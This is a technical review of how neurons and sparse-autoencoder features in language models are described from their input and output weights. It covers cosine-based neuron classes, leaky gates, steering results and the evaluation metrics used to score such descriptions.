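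They then took the 100 neurons whose output weights favored a single token most strongly, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the neuron's top 50 trigger texts continued with the favored token. This criterion is lenient enough that a neuron promoting *jail* passed with matches on only two of its 50 trigger texts (4%), while one promoting *part* matched on 92%.

A simple rule such as "after this text, predict this token" describes some neurons in the upper layers well, but it fits few neurons overall. Geva and colleagues suggest that the rule may fail in lower layers because their outputs aren't yet in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Even a neuron with a clear rule rarely determines what its layer predicts. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

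### Six classes of gated neuron

For each gated neuron, Gerstner and Schütze compute the cosines between its weight vectors w_gate, w_in and w_out. This takes less than a minute for a whole model and needs no corpus. It also avoids the problem of choosing a basis, because the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on how we label the directions. However, the cosines can show that a neuron strengthens the direction it reads without showing what that direction represents.

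They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes. For w_gate and w_out, only the size of the cosine matters, since flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses its sign. The last column of the table gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, calculated from the published counts.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | What the neuron does while its gate is open | Share |
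|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction it reads | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens whatever w_in finds, positive or negative | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Removes some of the direction it reads | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens whatever w_in finds | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, in proportion to w_in · x | 6.8% |
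| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction it doesn't read | 54.6% |

For example, let w_in and w_out both stand for the prediction *review*, and let w_gate stand for "the next token is a verb". This is a conditional enrichment neuron. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron promotes *review* further if the prediction already leans toward it, and suppresses it further if the prediction leans away. If w_in and w_gate swap roles, so that the gate and the output stand for *review*, the result is a proportional change neuron. It acts only when *review* is already a candidate, promoting it if the model predicts a verb and suppressing it if not.

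Textbook enrichment neurons, whose two reading vectors and output vector all lie along one line, are extremely rare. An output vector halfway between two orthogonal reading vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the neuron counts as an enrichment neuron even though it reads two unrelated directions. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons like this atypical, and 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B are atypical.

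In OLMo-7B's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a cosine at the 0.5 threshold essentially never happens by chance. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which means only a quarter of w_out's squared length lies along w_in, and the rest could represent something unrelated to w_in. The threshold also classifies a neuron with a cosine of 0.4 as orthogonal, even though that cosine is 25 times the typical value for random directions.

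The name "orthogonal output" is misleading for many of the neurons in that class. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted all the neurons of a layer by their cosines, they found no cluster around zero. Many orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centered somewhat above or below zero, so they probably strengthen or weaken what they read to some extent. The cosines also rarely come close to 1, so even the aligned neurons seem to write something related to what they read rather than an exact copy.

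### Enrichment early, depletion late

Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which the paper treats as representative, 25% of neurons write to a direction they also read from. The share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. The few in the last layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

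The details vary a good deal between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. These then almost disappear, but make up around 25% of each layer from 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion neurons, peaking at 17% in layer 9 of 16. Older models with plain neurons don't follow the pattern at all. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, the neurons whose output opposes their input are mostly in the earlier layers.

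They suggest that early-middle layers add facts related to whatever the text mentions, such as adding *Dublin* when the stream contains *Ireland*, and that late layers remove information the prediction doesn't need. This fits the depth pattern, but they hadn't tested it with ablations. The cosines alone don't show whether a neuron adds a related fact or merely amplifies what is already there.

### Double checking

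In most gated neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly orthogonal. According to Gerstner and Schütze, many of these neurons are still double-checking a single concept rather than combining two unrelated ones.

A neuron with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1) has orthogonal reading vectors, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with a concept whose direction is (1, 1). The neuron activates strongly and positively only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. If both reading vectors were (1, 0), it would activate positively on the whole half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. The orthogonal vectors therefore let it detect the concept more precisely.

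One of their examples is a neuron in layer 25 of OLMo-7B that activates on *Paris*. All three of its weight vectors relate to cities, although w_in isn't very similar to the other two. If the gate detects a city but w_in doesn't confirm it, the neuron subtracts its output vector. This promotes related readings that aren't cities, such as national governments, which is useful because *Paris* sometimes means the French government. A description of the output weights alone would have given "cities" and missed what decides between the two meanings.

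These are case studies of hand-picked neurons, mostly from the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and don't estimate how many neurons double check.

### When the choice between input and output matters

If w_in and w_out point in nearly the same direction, as in an enrichment neuron for *review*, a researcher will get much the same label by projecting either one onto the vocabulary. A conditional enrichment neuron also has a separate gate, though, and its output weights don't show the condition that the gate sets.

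The choice between input and output weights matters more when the two are orthogonal, because each vector can yield a label that the other couldn't. Neurons with orthogonal weights are also the most common kind, making up over half of the neurons in OLMo-7B and about three quarters of those in Llama-3.2-3B. However, orthogonal vectors can still have related meanings. For example, neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B has a cosine of only 0.07 between w_in and w_out, but it reads predictions such as *here* and *therein* and promotes *there*. Its strongest positive activation was on the words "here or".

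Opposed weights are the easiest to misinterpret, because the two labels seem to agree. Gerstner and Schütze's depletion neuron for *again* has a cosine of −0.85 between w_in and w_out. *Again* is prominent in the projections of both vectors, so someone who compared only the topics would conclude that the neuron detects *again* and promotes it. In most cases it does the reverse. The label needs to include what the neuron does with the topic as well as the topic itself, and we can work that out only from the two vectors together.

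### What an aligned neuron does when its gate is closed

The weights alone don't determine whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a direction, because a closed gate (one with a negative input) weakly reverses the neuron's effect. Suppose w_in and w_out are the same unit vector r, and w_in · x = 1. With a gate input of 2, Swish gives 1.76, so the neuron adds 1.76r and strengthens r. With a gate input of −1, Swish gives −0.27, so the neuron subtracts 0.27r and weakens r.

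*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) adds up this effect over all the neurons in ten gated models. At a typical token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons have aligned input and output weights, counting a neuron as aligned if the dot product of the two (weighted by the normalization's gains) is positive, however small. Because so many aligned neurons have closed gates, their small subtractions add up. When a direction is present in the stream, the next MLP layer writes against it by 15% to 46% of its size on average, though a fifth to a third of individual directions grow instead.

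They also tested whether closed gates cause this effect. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. Before this training, the outputs of neighboring layers partly canceled, with an average cosine of −0.18. Afterwards the average was +0.02, while a control model that kept the usual gate function stayed at −0.17. The modified model also predicted text somewhat worse.

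This complicates Gerstner and Schütze's account of enrichment. Most neurons in the early-middle layers of these models may be built to strengthen what they read, yet those layers can still shrink the average direction passing through them. An aligned neuron strengthens its concept when its gate is open, which happens in a minority of contexts but has a much larger effect each time. The label "enrichment neuron" describes only this behavior. Weights alone don't show which behavior dominates for a particular neuron, so a researcher also has to record its activations on real text to see how often the gate is open.

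### A gated neuron without its nonlinearity

If we drop the gate function f, one can write out everything a gated neuron does in a short formula. Dam and Gopalakrishnan mention that Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyze gated layers in this simplified form. The activation becomes a product of two dot products. Writing g for w_gate and u for w_in, and taking them to be orthogonal and of length 1,

(g · x)(u · x) = ½(p · x)² − ½(q · x)²

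where p = (g + u)/√2 and q = (g − u)/√2. One can check this by expanding the squares. In matrix terms, the activation is xᵀBx with

B = ½(guᵀ + ugᵀ)

and p and q are eigenvectors of B, directions that B stretches without turning. Their eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Every direction perpendicular to both g and u has an eigenvalue of zero and doesn't affect the neuron.

This is easier to describe than "gate times linear input". The neuron adds w_out to the extent that p is present and subtracts it to the extent that q is present. In double checking, p is the concept that both reading vectors detect, and q is the case where the gate detects the concept but w_in does not.

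If g and u have cosine c, the eigenvalues are (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2. For most neurons, c is roughly zero, so the two eigenvalues are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For the *again* neuron, c is −0.72 and the eigenvalues are 0.14 and −0.86, so the formula predicts the sign of its activations no better than the cosine itself does.

The formula is exact only without f. Swish multiplies its input t by σ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with t. The real activation is therefore

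(g · x)(u · x) σ(g · x)

and no fixed matrix B can reproduce it, because σ(g · x) changes with x. The most obvious error concerns opposite inputs. Squares ignore signs, so the simplified neuron responds equally to x and −x. If g · x and u · x are both 3, it gives 9 in both cases. With Swish, the activation is about 8.6 for x and about 0.4 for −x.

These two numbers add up to 9 because f(t) − f(−t) = t for both Swish and GELU, so the real activations on x and −x always sum to the simplified one. The eigenvectors therefore describe the pair of opposite inputs correctly, but they can't show that the gate lets one through and nearly blocks the other. This makes the simplified form better for finding which directions interact than for predicting when a neuron fires.

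### How well each side can be read at different depths

The clearest evidence on how input and output descriptions vary with depth is about SAE features. A feature's two descriptions tend to agree more than a neuron's do.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* projects each feature's encoder direction with W_E to find the tokens the feature recognizes, and its decoder direction with W_U to find the tokens it promotes. A projection passes if its top ten tokens are similar in both spelling and meaning and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. The thresholds come from the median feature of a chosen layer, so the pass rates are relative and useful mainly for showing changes with depth.

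In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where W_E and W_U are the same matrix, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. The pattern is similar for both projections. This similarity adds little information, because the encoder and decoder directions are close to each other and both are projected with the same matrix, so the results could hardly differ.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, the input-side pass rate is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The output-side rate rises from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Someone who used only one projection would find most features meaningless in a large part of the model. Using both covers the first and last layers but not all those between, since the two rates cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%.

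Features that tokens don't describe may still affect attention. The paper also measures how strongly each feature's decoder direction affects the next attention layer's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions attend to which. In the Gemma models, this influence peaks in the middle layers, where the token projections do worst. So a joint description that uses only tokens would miss some features on both the input and output sides.

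To test whether the projections predict a feature's effect on the output, the paper removed features from the model on the prompts that activated them most. It paired each feature that passed with one that failed, matching them by the position where they fired and the approximate length of their decoder vectors. Removing the passing feature caused the larger change in the score of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones.

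Some of this gap is built in, because features pass partly by concentrating their scores on a few tokens. The comparison also supports only claims about outputs, since setting a feature to zero removes what its decoder writes, and the result would be the same whatever made the feature fire. The paper accordingly doesn't use the ablation to test the input-side projection. Its claim that early features in Llama respond to particular tokens therefore has weaker support than its claim that late features promote them.

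### Input features, output features and steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each SAE feature an input score and an output score. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's decoder direction is projected through the unembedding matrix W_U.

- The **input score** is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.
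- The **output score** measures how likely the best-placed token from the list becomes when one forces the feature to be very active on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One study scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the models mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

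Few features score high on both input and output, partly because of how the scores are defined. A feature that fires on a token and also promotes that token would encourage the model to repeat itself. A feature that predicts the next word will usually fire on the word before it, which needn't be among the tokens the feature promotes. A feature with an input score of zero may therefore still have a clear trigger that differs from the tokens it promotes.

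A feature in layer 8 fires on *primary*, and its decoder direction also points toward *primary*. When Arad and colleagues steered the model by setting this feature's activation very high, the model wrote "school" over and over. They count this as a failure because the output wasn't about the word *primary*, but it makes sense if later layers use the feature as a sign that the last word was *primary* and predict what usually follows. Similarly, steering with a feature for *contact* produced "lenses". The key–value picture of a neuron would lead us to expect this difference between what activates a unit and what the model then produces.

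The output score is much more useful than the input score for steering. Without selection, the 20 listed tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per generated text, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with output scores of at least 0.9. This comparison favors selection by output score because the same token list is used to select features and to measure success. Arad and colleagues therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions.

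| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | SAE score published with AxBench | Their own run, all features | Their own run, output score at least 0.1 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

The advertised two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the paper's filtered features with the published scores. But the paper's own run scored much higher than the published one even before filtering. Filtering alone raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with a particular feature, so the filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the averages for the other methods cover all concepts.

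So selecting by output does help, but less than claimed, and asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well. The result only partially supports joint descriptions, since steering depends mainly on the output side. By looking at both input and output, a researcher can see that the texts that activate a feature may be a poor guide to its effects.

### More ways to be wrong

A joint description contains more claims than a description of one side, and each claim can be wrong. Suppose the input half and the output half of each description are independently right 60% of the time. Then 36% of the descriptions pass if a judge requires both halves to be right, and 84% pass if one correct half is enough. The score therefore depends heavily on the judge's rule. Ensembles, which place several descriptions side by side, have the same problem.

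A language model that writes the description may also invent a connection between the input and the output. For the hypothetical neuron from the first section, whose input label is "business" and whose output label is "conflict", it might well produce "hostile takeovers". This description sounds more insightful than either label, but it would be wrong because the neuron fires just as strongly on a friendly merger.

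Testing the input and output descriptions separately can't catch that kind of error. A better test would use the full description to predict, for a new text, whether switching off the neuron makes a named token more or less likely. This requires knowing whether the neuron fires, with which sign, and what it writes. The ablations in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* come close to this test, but they use prompts on which the feature is already known to fire, so they don't test whether the description predicts firing.

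*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), the ROTATE paper, notes that a neuron's output channels all act together, so a description of both input and output can be fairly short. If a neuron has five triggers and writes four concepts, each trigger produces the same mixture of those concepts, varying only in strength and sign. Nine labels and the signs are therefore enough, instead of twenty rules linking each trigger to each concept.

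A researcher can also use the cosines to decide how much to write. If w_in and w_out are strongly aligned or opposed, the description may need only one topic, a verb and the gate's condition. About 38% of the neurons in OLMo-7B fit this case. Most of the others need separate labels for what they read and what they write, and a joint description of those neurons can be no better than the two labels it combines.

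## Which test should decide between the descriptions

People who describe neurons in different ways disagree about what a description has to get right, but seldom about what a neuron's weights are or when it fires. A test could settle this disagreement only if everyone accepted the test, and each kind of description tends to do best on tests of what it was designed to capture.

### The input test and the output test

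Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions on both input and output tests. They sampled 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each of its 32 layers, and 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small. For each unit they collected descriptions based on activating inputs (MaxAct), on output weights (VocabProj) and on the effects of clamping the unit (TokenChange). For the neurons they added MaxAct++, which chooses among candidate descriptions using a simulator.

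They also combined methods in two ways. In the *raw* ensemble, a language model receives the evidence from several methods and writes one short description. The *concatenated* ensemble joins the methods' finished descriptions.

In the **input test**, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. A sentence's activation is the unit's highest activation on any of its tokens. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first five sentences than for the neutral ones.

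In the **output test**, the researchers clamp the unit's activation while the model continues three openings such as "I think". They use four clamping values, two positive and two negative, chosen to shift the model's next-token probabilities by fixed amounts. This gives 12 short texts. They make two more sets of 12 in the same way, each by clamping a random unit. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and all three sets, and the description passes if GPT-4o mini picks the set made by clamping the described unit.

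These are the pass rates for neurons, in percent. The 95% margins are between 1.2 and 1.9 points.

| Description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | **89.8** | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | **45.8** |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Raw ensemble, MaxAct + VocabProj | 86.7 | 40.7 |
| Raw ensemble, MaxAct + TokenChange | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| Raw ensemble, VocabProj + TokenChange | 72.4 | 44.3 |
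| Raw ensemble, all three | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Concatenated, all three | 84.9 | 44.6 |

MaxAct scores 14 points higher than VocabProj on the input test and 9 points lower on the output test. The researchers' blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, calls this kind of result unsurprising, which seems right.

For neurons, MaxAct++ has the best input score and VocabProj alone has the best output score, though VocabProj's lead over the concatenated ensemble is within the margin of error. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that combining the input and output sides gives the best performance on both tests. The concatenated ensemble is still a good compromise, since it comes within about a point of MaxAct on inputs and of VocabProj on outputs. It contains both of their descriptions word for word, so it should keep most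 of what each can do.

The claim holds up better for SAE features. Each cell below gives the input score, then the output score.

| SAE features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Raw, all three | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
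| Llama, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

MaxAct beats the other two single methods on the input test every time. On the output test, VocabProj beats MaxAct in only three of the six rows and loses by almost 8 points in Llama's residual stream, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output methods win this test for all models and feature types. What an SAE feature detects is usually close to what it writes, so a description of its inputs can do well on outputs too, but neurons aren't guaranteed to have this property.

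### What guessing would score

A judge who ignored the description would pick the right set one time in three, so 33.3% is the floor on the output test. Suppose that the judge either recognizes the right set, which happens for a share k of neurons, or guesses. The score is then

s = k + (1 − k)/3

For VocabProj, k is 19%, and for MaxAct it is 5%. So even VocabProj, which wins the output test, identifies the neuron's effect less than one time in five.

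The output test measures both how accurate a unit's description is and how easily the unit can steer the model, so the four out of five VocabProj descriptions that fail it are not necessarily wrong. Clamping a single neuron may change the text too little for anyone to recognize the effect. For example, an entropy neuron mainly changes the model's confidence, so the judge could find no effect in the text even if the neuron's description were perfect.

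An irrelevant description of a gated neuron should pass the input test about half the time, because the neuron's activation is practically never exactly zero and so one of the two averages will be higher. Correcting for this floor in the same way gives 71% for MaxAct and 42% for VocabProj. Taken at face value, the corrected scores would mean that VocabProj describes a neuron's inputs better than its outputs, which is a good reason not to compare scores across the two tests.

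Even the baseline of one half is unreliable. If the "activating" sentences tend to be longer than the neutral ones, they have more chances to contain a high value. When activations are unrelated to the description, a 20-token sentence has a higher maximum than a 15-token sentence 57% of the time. Averaging over five sentences makes the longer set win more often. Scoring deliberately mismatched descriptions would show the actual baseline, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give one only for the output test.

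SAE features have a much lower floor. A feature is exactly zero on most text, and if it is zero on all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the description fails. Let p be the probability that a sentence activates the feature when the description is irrelevant. The chance of passing is then about

½ [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]

The score expected from guessing is 20% for a feature that fires in one sentence in twenty, and under 5% for one that fires in one in a hundred. VocabProj's 6.3% on GPT-2's MLP features looks far worse than chance if chance is 50%, but it may be at or above the actual chance level.

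**Input scores for neurons and SAE features can't be compared.** The rule gives sparse units lower scores, and SAE training aims for sparsity. VocabProj scores 71.2% for neurons and 50.1% for Gemma's residual-stream features, but the neuron score is 21 points above its floor, while the feature score could be more than 40 points above its own. The higher score for neurons therefore doesn't show that they are easier to describe.

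### What the instructions reward

The prompts given to the sentence writer and the judge affect which description wins. The sentence writer only has to produce sentences that it is confident will work, and doesn't have to cover every group of inputs that a description mentions. A description listing six themes can therefore pass even if only one of them works. The output judge is told to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes, which probably helps VocabProj and TokenChange because their descriptions come from lists of tokens.

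The input test also ignores negative activations, since it takes the highest value in each sentence. If a gated neuron subtracts its output vector on texts about courts, a description that says so will score little higher for it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked their results against human judgment twice, both times on SAE features rather than neurons. First, three graduate students did the judge's task for 100 features, and a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators favored the model (p = 0.03). Then six graduate students rated three descriptions for each of 100 features from Gemma. They preferred MaxAct on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the raw ensemble on both, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than expected. The researchers suspect this is because people struggle to spot subtle changes across many texts. They also acknowledge that MaxAct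 may have benefited because the raters saw the data its descriptions came from.

Passing both tests doesn't determine what a description says, either. Among 100 Gemma features whose MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions each passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%.

### Activating "dead" features

One experiment tested whether output weights can help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features never fire on the corpus used to describe them, so MaxAct has no activating examples to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these dead features from Gemma-2-2B and tried to activate each one with 150 sentences written from its VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, plus 1,450 sequences of tokens from the same two methods. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features with at least one prompt.

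This supports the argument that recordings miss what the corpus doesn't contain, but it is much weaker evidence for the descriptions. Written sentences activated only 12% of the revived features, whereas 73% responded to a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. With 1,600 attempts per feature, random tokens might also have revived many of them, and the experiment has no random-token control. Output directions are also an unusually good clue to the inputs of SAE features. They should be a worse clue for the 55% of neurons in OLMo-7B whose output is roughly orthogonal to what they read.

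### Testing what an explanation claims

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already separated the input and output sides in an audit of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL explanations. The audit is now mostly of historical interest because the explanations and the model are old, but its input test is stricter than the later one. It counts an error whenever the neuron fails to fire on a text that matches the explanation or fires on one that doesn't.

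For 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation, precision (the share of matching texts on which the neuron fired) was 64% and recall (the share of its firings that were on matching texts) was 50%. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random.

Such explanations could score well in simulation because the score uses only five top-activating texts and five random ones, which can miss an explanation's errors. The paper gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", there is a 95% chance that none of the five random texts does, and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. Sampling texts that fit the explanation reveals the mistake, because about half of them will contain "2001". Within this high-scoring group, the simulation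 score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1.

The audit's causal test is more demanding. It replaces a neuron's activation on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" with the value it had when the prompt said 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The audit ran tasks like this for numbers, verbs, locations and times, replacing larger and larger groups of neurons. Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones, except on numbers. Neurons chosen because their recorded activations correlated with the relevant tokens did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

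So recordings of activations did contain information about causal roles, but the written explanations omitted it. But the paper found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the model's answer. If one neuron's effect is too small to change an answer, a test that only checks answers will reject every description of that neuron, including correct ones. A fair causal test of single neurons has to measure smaller effects, such as changes in logits.

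### Metrics that don't change when the labels do

Before using a test to choose between descriptions, we can check whether it detects bad ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, did this for 18 metrics from work on input descriptions. Their framework needs only two lists: how strongly a neuron activates on each input, and whether the described concept is present in that input. To test the metrics, they corrupted the second list in two ways.

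- The **missing labels** check deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The **extra labels** check adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A metric passes if, in each check, its score falls by at least a small set amount for more than 90% of neurons. The checks covered real units from vision and language models and idealized neurons that match their concept perfectly. A second experiment used neurons whose concept was already known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct concepts above incorrect ones, with a perfect score of 1.

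| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (only strongly activating inputs) | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Correlation fails if top activations make up half the sample, as they did in OpenAI's version. The formula is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the sample as well as the metric.

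The mean activation difference matters most here, because the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues checks whether this difference is above zero. Suppose a neuron activates at 1 on the four texts about pets in a corpus of 10,000 and at 0 on the rest. The correct label gives a difference of 1 between the mean activation on the texts it covers and the mean on all the others. A label that covers only two of the four gives almost the same difference, 1 − 2/9,998, or 0.9998. A label that covers all four plus four unrelated texts gives 0.5.

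Keeping only the sign of the difference makes this worse. All three differences are positive, so the thresholded version can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Generated sentences have the same problem. If the description is "animals" and one animal sentence in three mentions a pet, at least one of five sentences will activate the neuron 87% of the time, and the description will then pass as long as the neutral sentences don't activate it too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a binary threshold may oversimplify. Averaged over thousands of units, the test can still detect that one method's descriptions are wrong more often than another's, but not that they are less precise.

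Uniform sampling requires a large sample when a neuron rarely fires. Generating sentences avoids this problem, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it leaves the concept's labels incomplete, which favors descriptions that are too narrow.

Their checks cover only input descriptions. The output test seems to have the same weakness, because its two distractors come from random units. If the correct texts are about battles, the judge will probably choose the same set whether the description is "war", "violence" or "bad news". Taking the distractors from units with similar output weights would give precise descriptions an advantage over vague ones.

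### Predicting unseen inputs

The first possible test is how well a description predicts the neuron's activation on new text. A learned predictor is fitted to do this, so it should score highest, with MaxAct lower. Output weights should score lowest, since they don't affect whether the neuron fires.

The right test for the input weights is less clear. The weights give the exact activation for a known x, but a verbal description of them may predict activations no better than a summary of examples does.

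The result also depends on which text is used for the test. Held-out text from the same corpus favors the predictor, including any correlates it has learned. Text from elsewhere, or text edited to break the correlation, favors the input weights. For example, ROTATE's descriptions did comparatively well on a second corpus. Testing on unseen text therefore still requires deciding which inputs matter, and people who want to monitor one company's emails will choose differently from people looking for a hidden trigger phrase.

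### Predicting the effects of interventions

Many researchers prefer descriptions that predict what happens when they change something. But three changes to the same invented neuron, which reads "business" and writes "conflict", call for different descriptions.

We need only the output weights to predict what clamping a neuron's activation adds to the residual stream. We need the input weights to predict whether the neuron keeps firing when an editor replaces "bidding" with "making offers", and a joint description to predict what switching it off changes on a particular contract.

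An intervention favors whichever description covers the place where we intervene. The output test clamps the neuron, and TokenChange also clamps it to find its description, so the test somewhat favors TokenChange, just as a test of activations somewhat favors MaxAct++.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier work that found a negative correlation between several input-side scores and an intervention-based one. If that holds more widely, choosing descriptions by their input-side scores could favor ones that are worse for steering.

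### Brevity

A description has to be short enough to read, or there would be no reason to prefer it to the weights. If brevity were the only test, it would be better to describe a neuron by its output, because a plain neuron always writes the same vector, while the texts that trigger it can fall into many unrelated groups.

But a brief description is useful only if it is also accurate, and language-model scorers complicate the trade-off between the two. In a project for the fall 2025 SPAR research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne had experts write careful explanations of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. On 27 features, a language model using the experts' explanations correctly judged which sentences activated the feature 58% of the time, compared with 85% for explanations from a standard automatic pipeline. The explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while an expert's version that also covered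 "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. For another feature, an expert's explanation that it anticipates words related to applications scored 55%, while a description of its inputs scored 85.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that the scorer penalizes explanations for including qualifications and output effects. That seems likely, but the experts wrote their explanations to meet the project's own criteria for a good explanation, so the claim that the expert explanations were better rests partly on those criteria. They may also have been harder to apply, which would be a defect in a description.

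Information theory offers a principled way to trade length against accuracy: count the bits needed to state the description plus the bits needed to correct its errors. For roughly Gaussian activations, a description whose predictions have correlation ρ with the truth saves

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

bits per activation. At ρ = 0.38, this is 0.11 bits. If a word costs about 10 bits, a 20-word description pays for itself after about 1,800 activations. Doubling its length to reach ρ = 0.42 pays only after another 200 bits' worth of savings, which takes about 7,300 activations.

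So the best length depends on how many activations we want to predict. A single phrase is best for a few thousand, while a long list of conditions is best for several million. In the latter case, somebody who has x might as well use the two reading vectors themselves, which take about 131,000 bits in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The formula isn't neutral, because we have to choose the number of activations and decide that the description should save bits on activations rather than on effects on the output.

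### When one description is better for every purpose

The test that seems most neutral is to predict, for a random text, how removing the neuron would change each token's logit. This covers the neuron's whole contribution, including its firing, sign and direction. Testers still have to choose, based on what the description is for, which texts to use, what value replaces the activation, and whether a small change on many tokens matters more than a large change on a few.

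Even without choosing a purpose, we can call one description better than another if it does at least as well on every test and better on some. Among the neuron scores, MaxAct++ beats MaxAct on both tests, and the concatenated ensemble beats TokenChange on both, although both leads on the output test are within the margin of error. MaxAct++, the concatenated ensemble and VocabProj can't be ranked this way because, of any two, each does better on a different test. Choosing among them therefore depends on whether inputs or outputs matter more. The comparison also ignores length, which would count against the concatenated ensemble.

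### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to score input weights, output weights and a fitted predictor on the same neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include output weights and a description chosen with a simulator, but nothing derived from a neuron's input weights. The ROTATE experiments compare input weights with MaxAct++, but only on how well each describes what activates the neuron.

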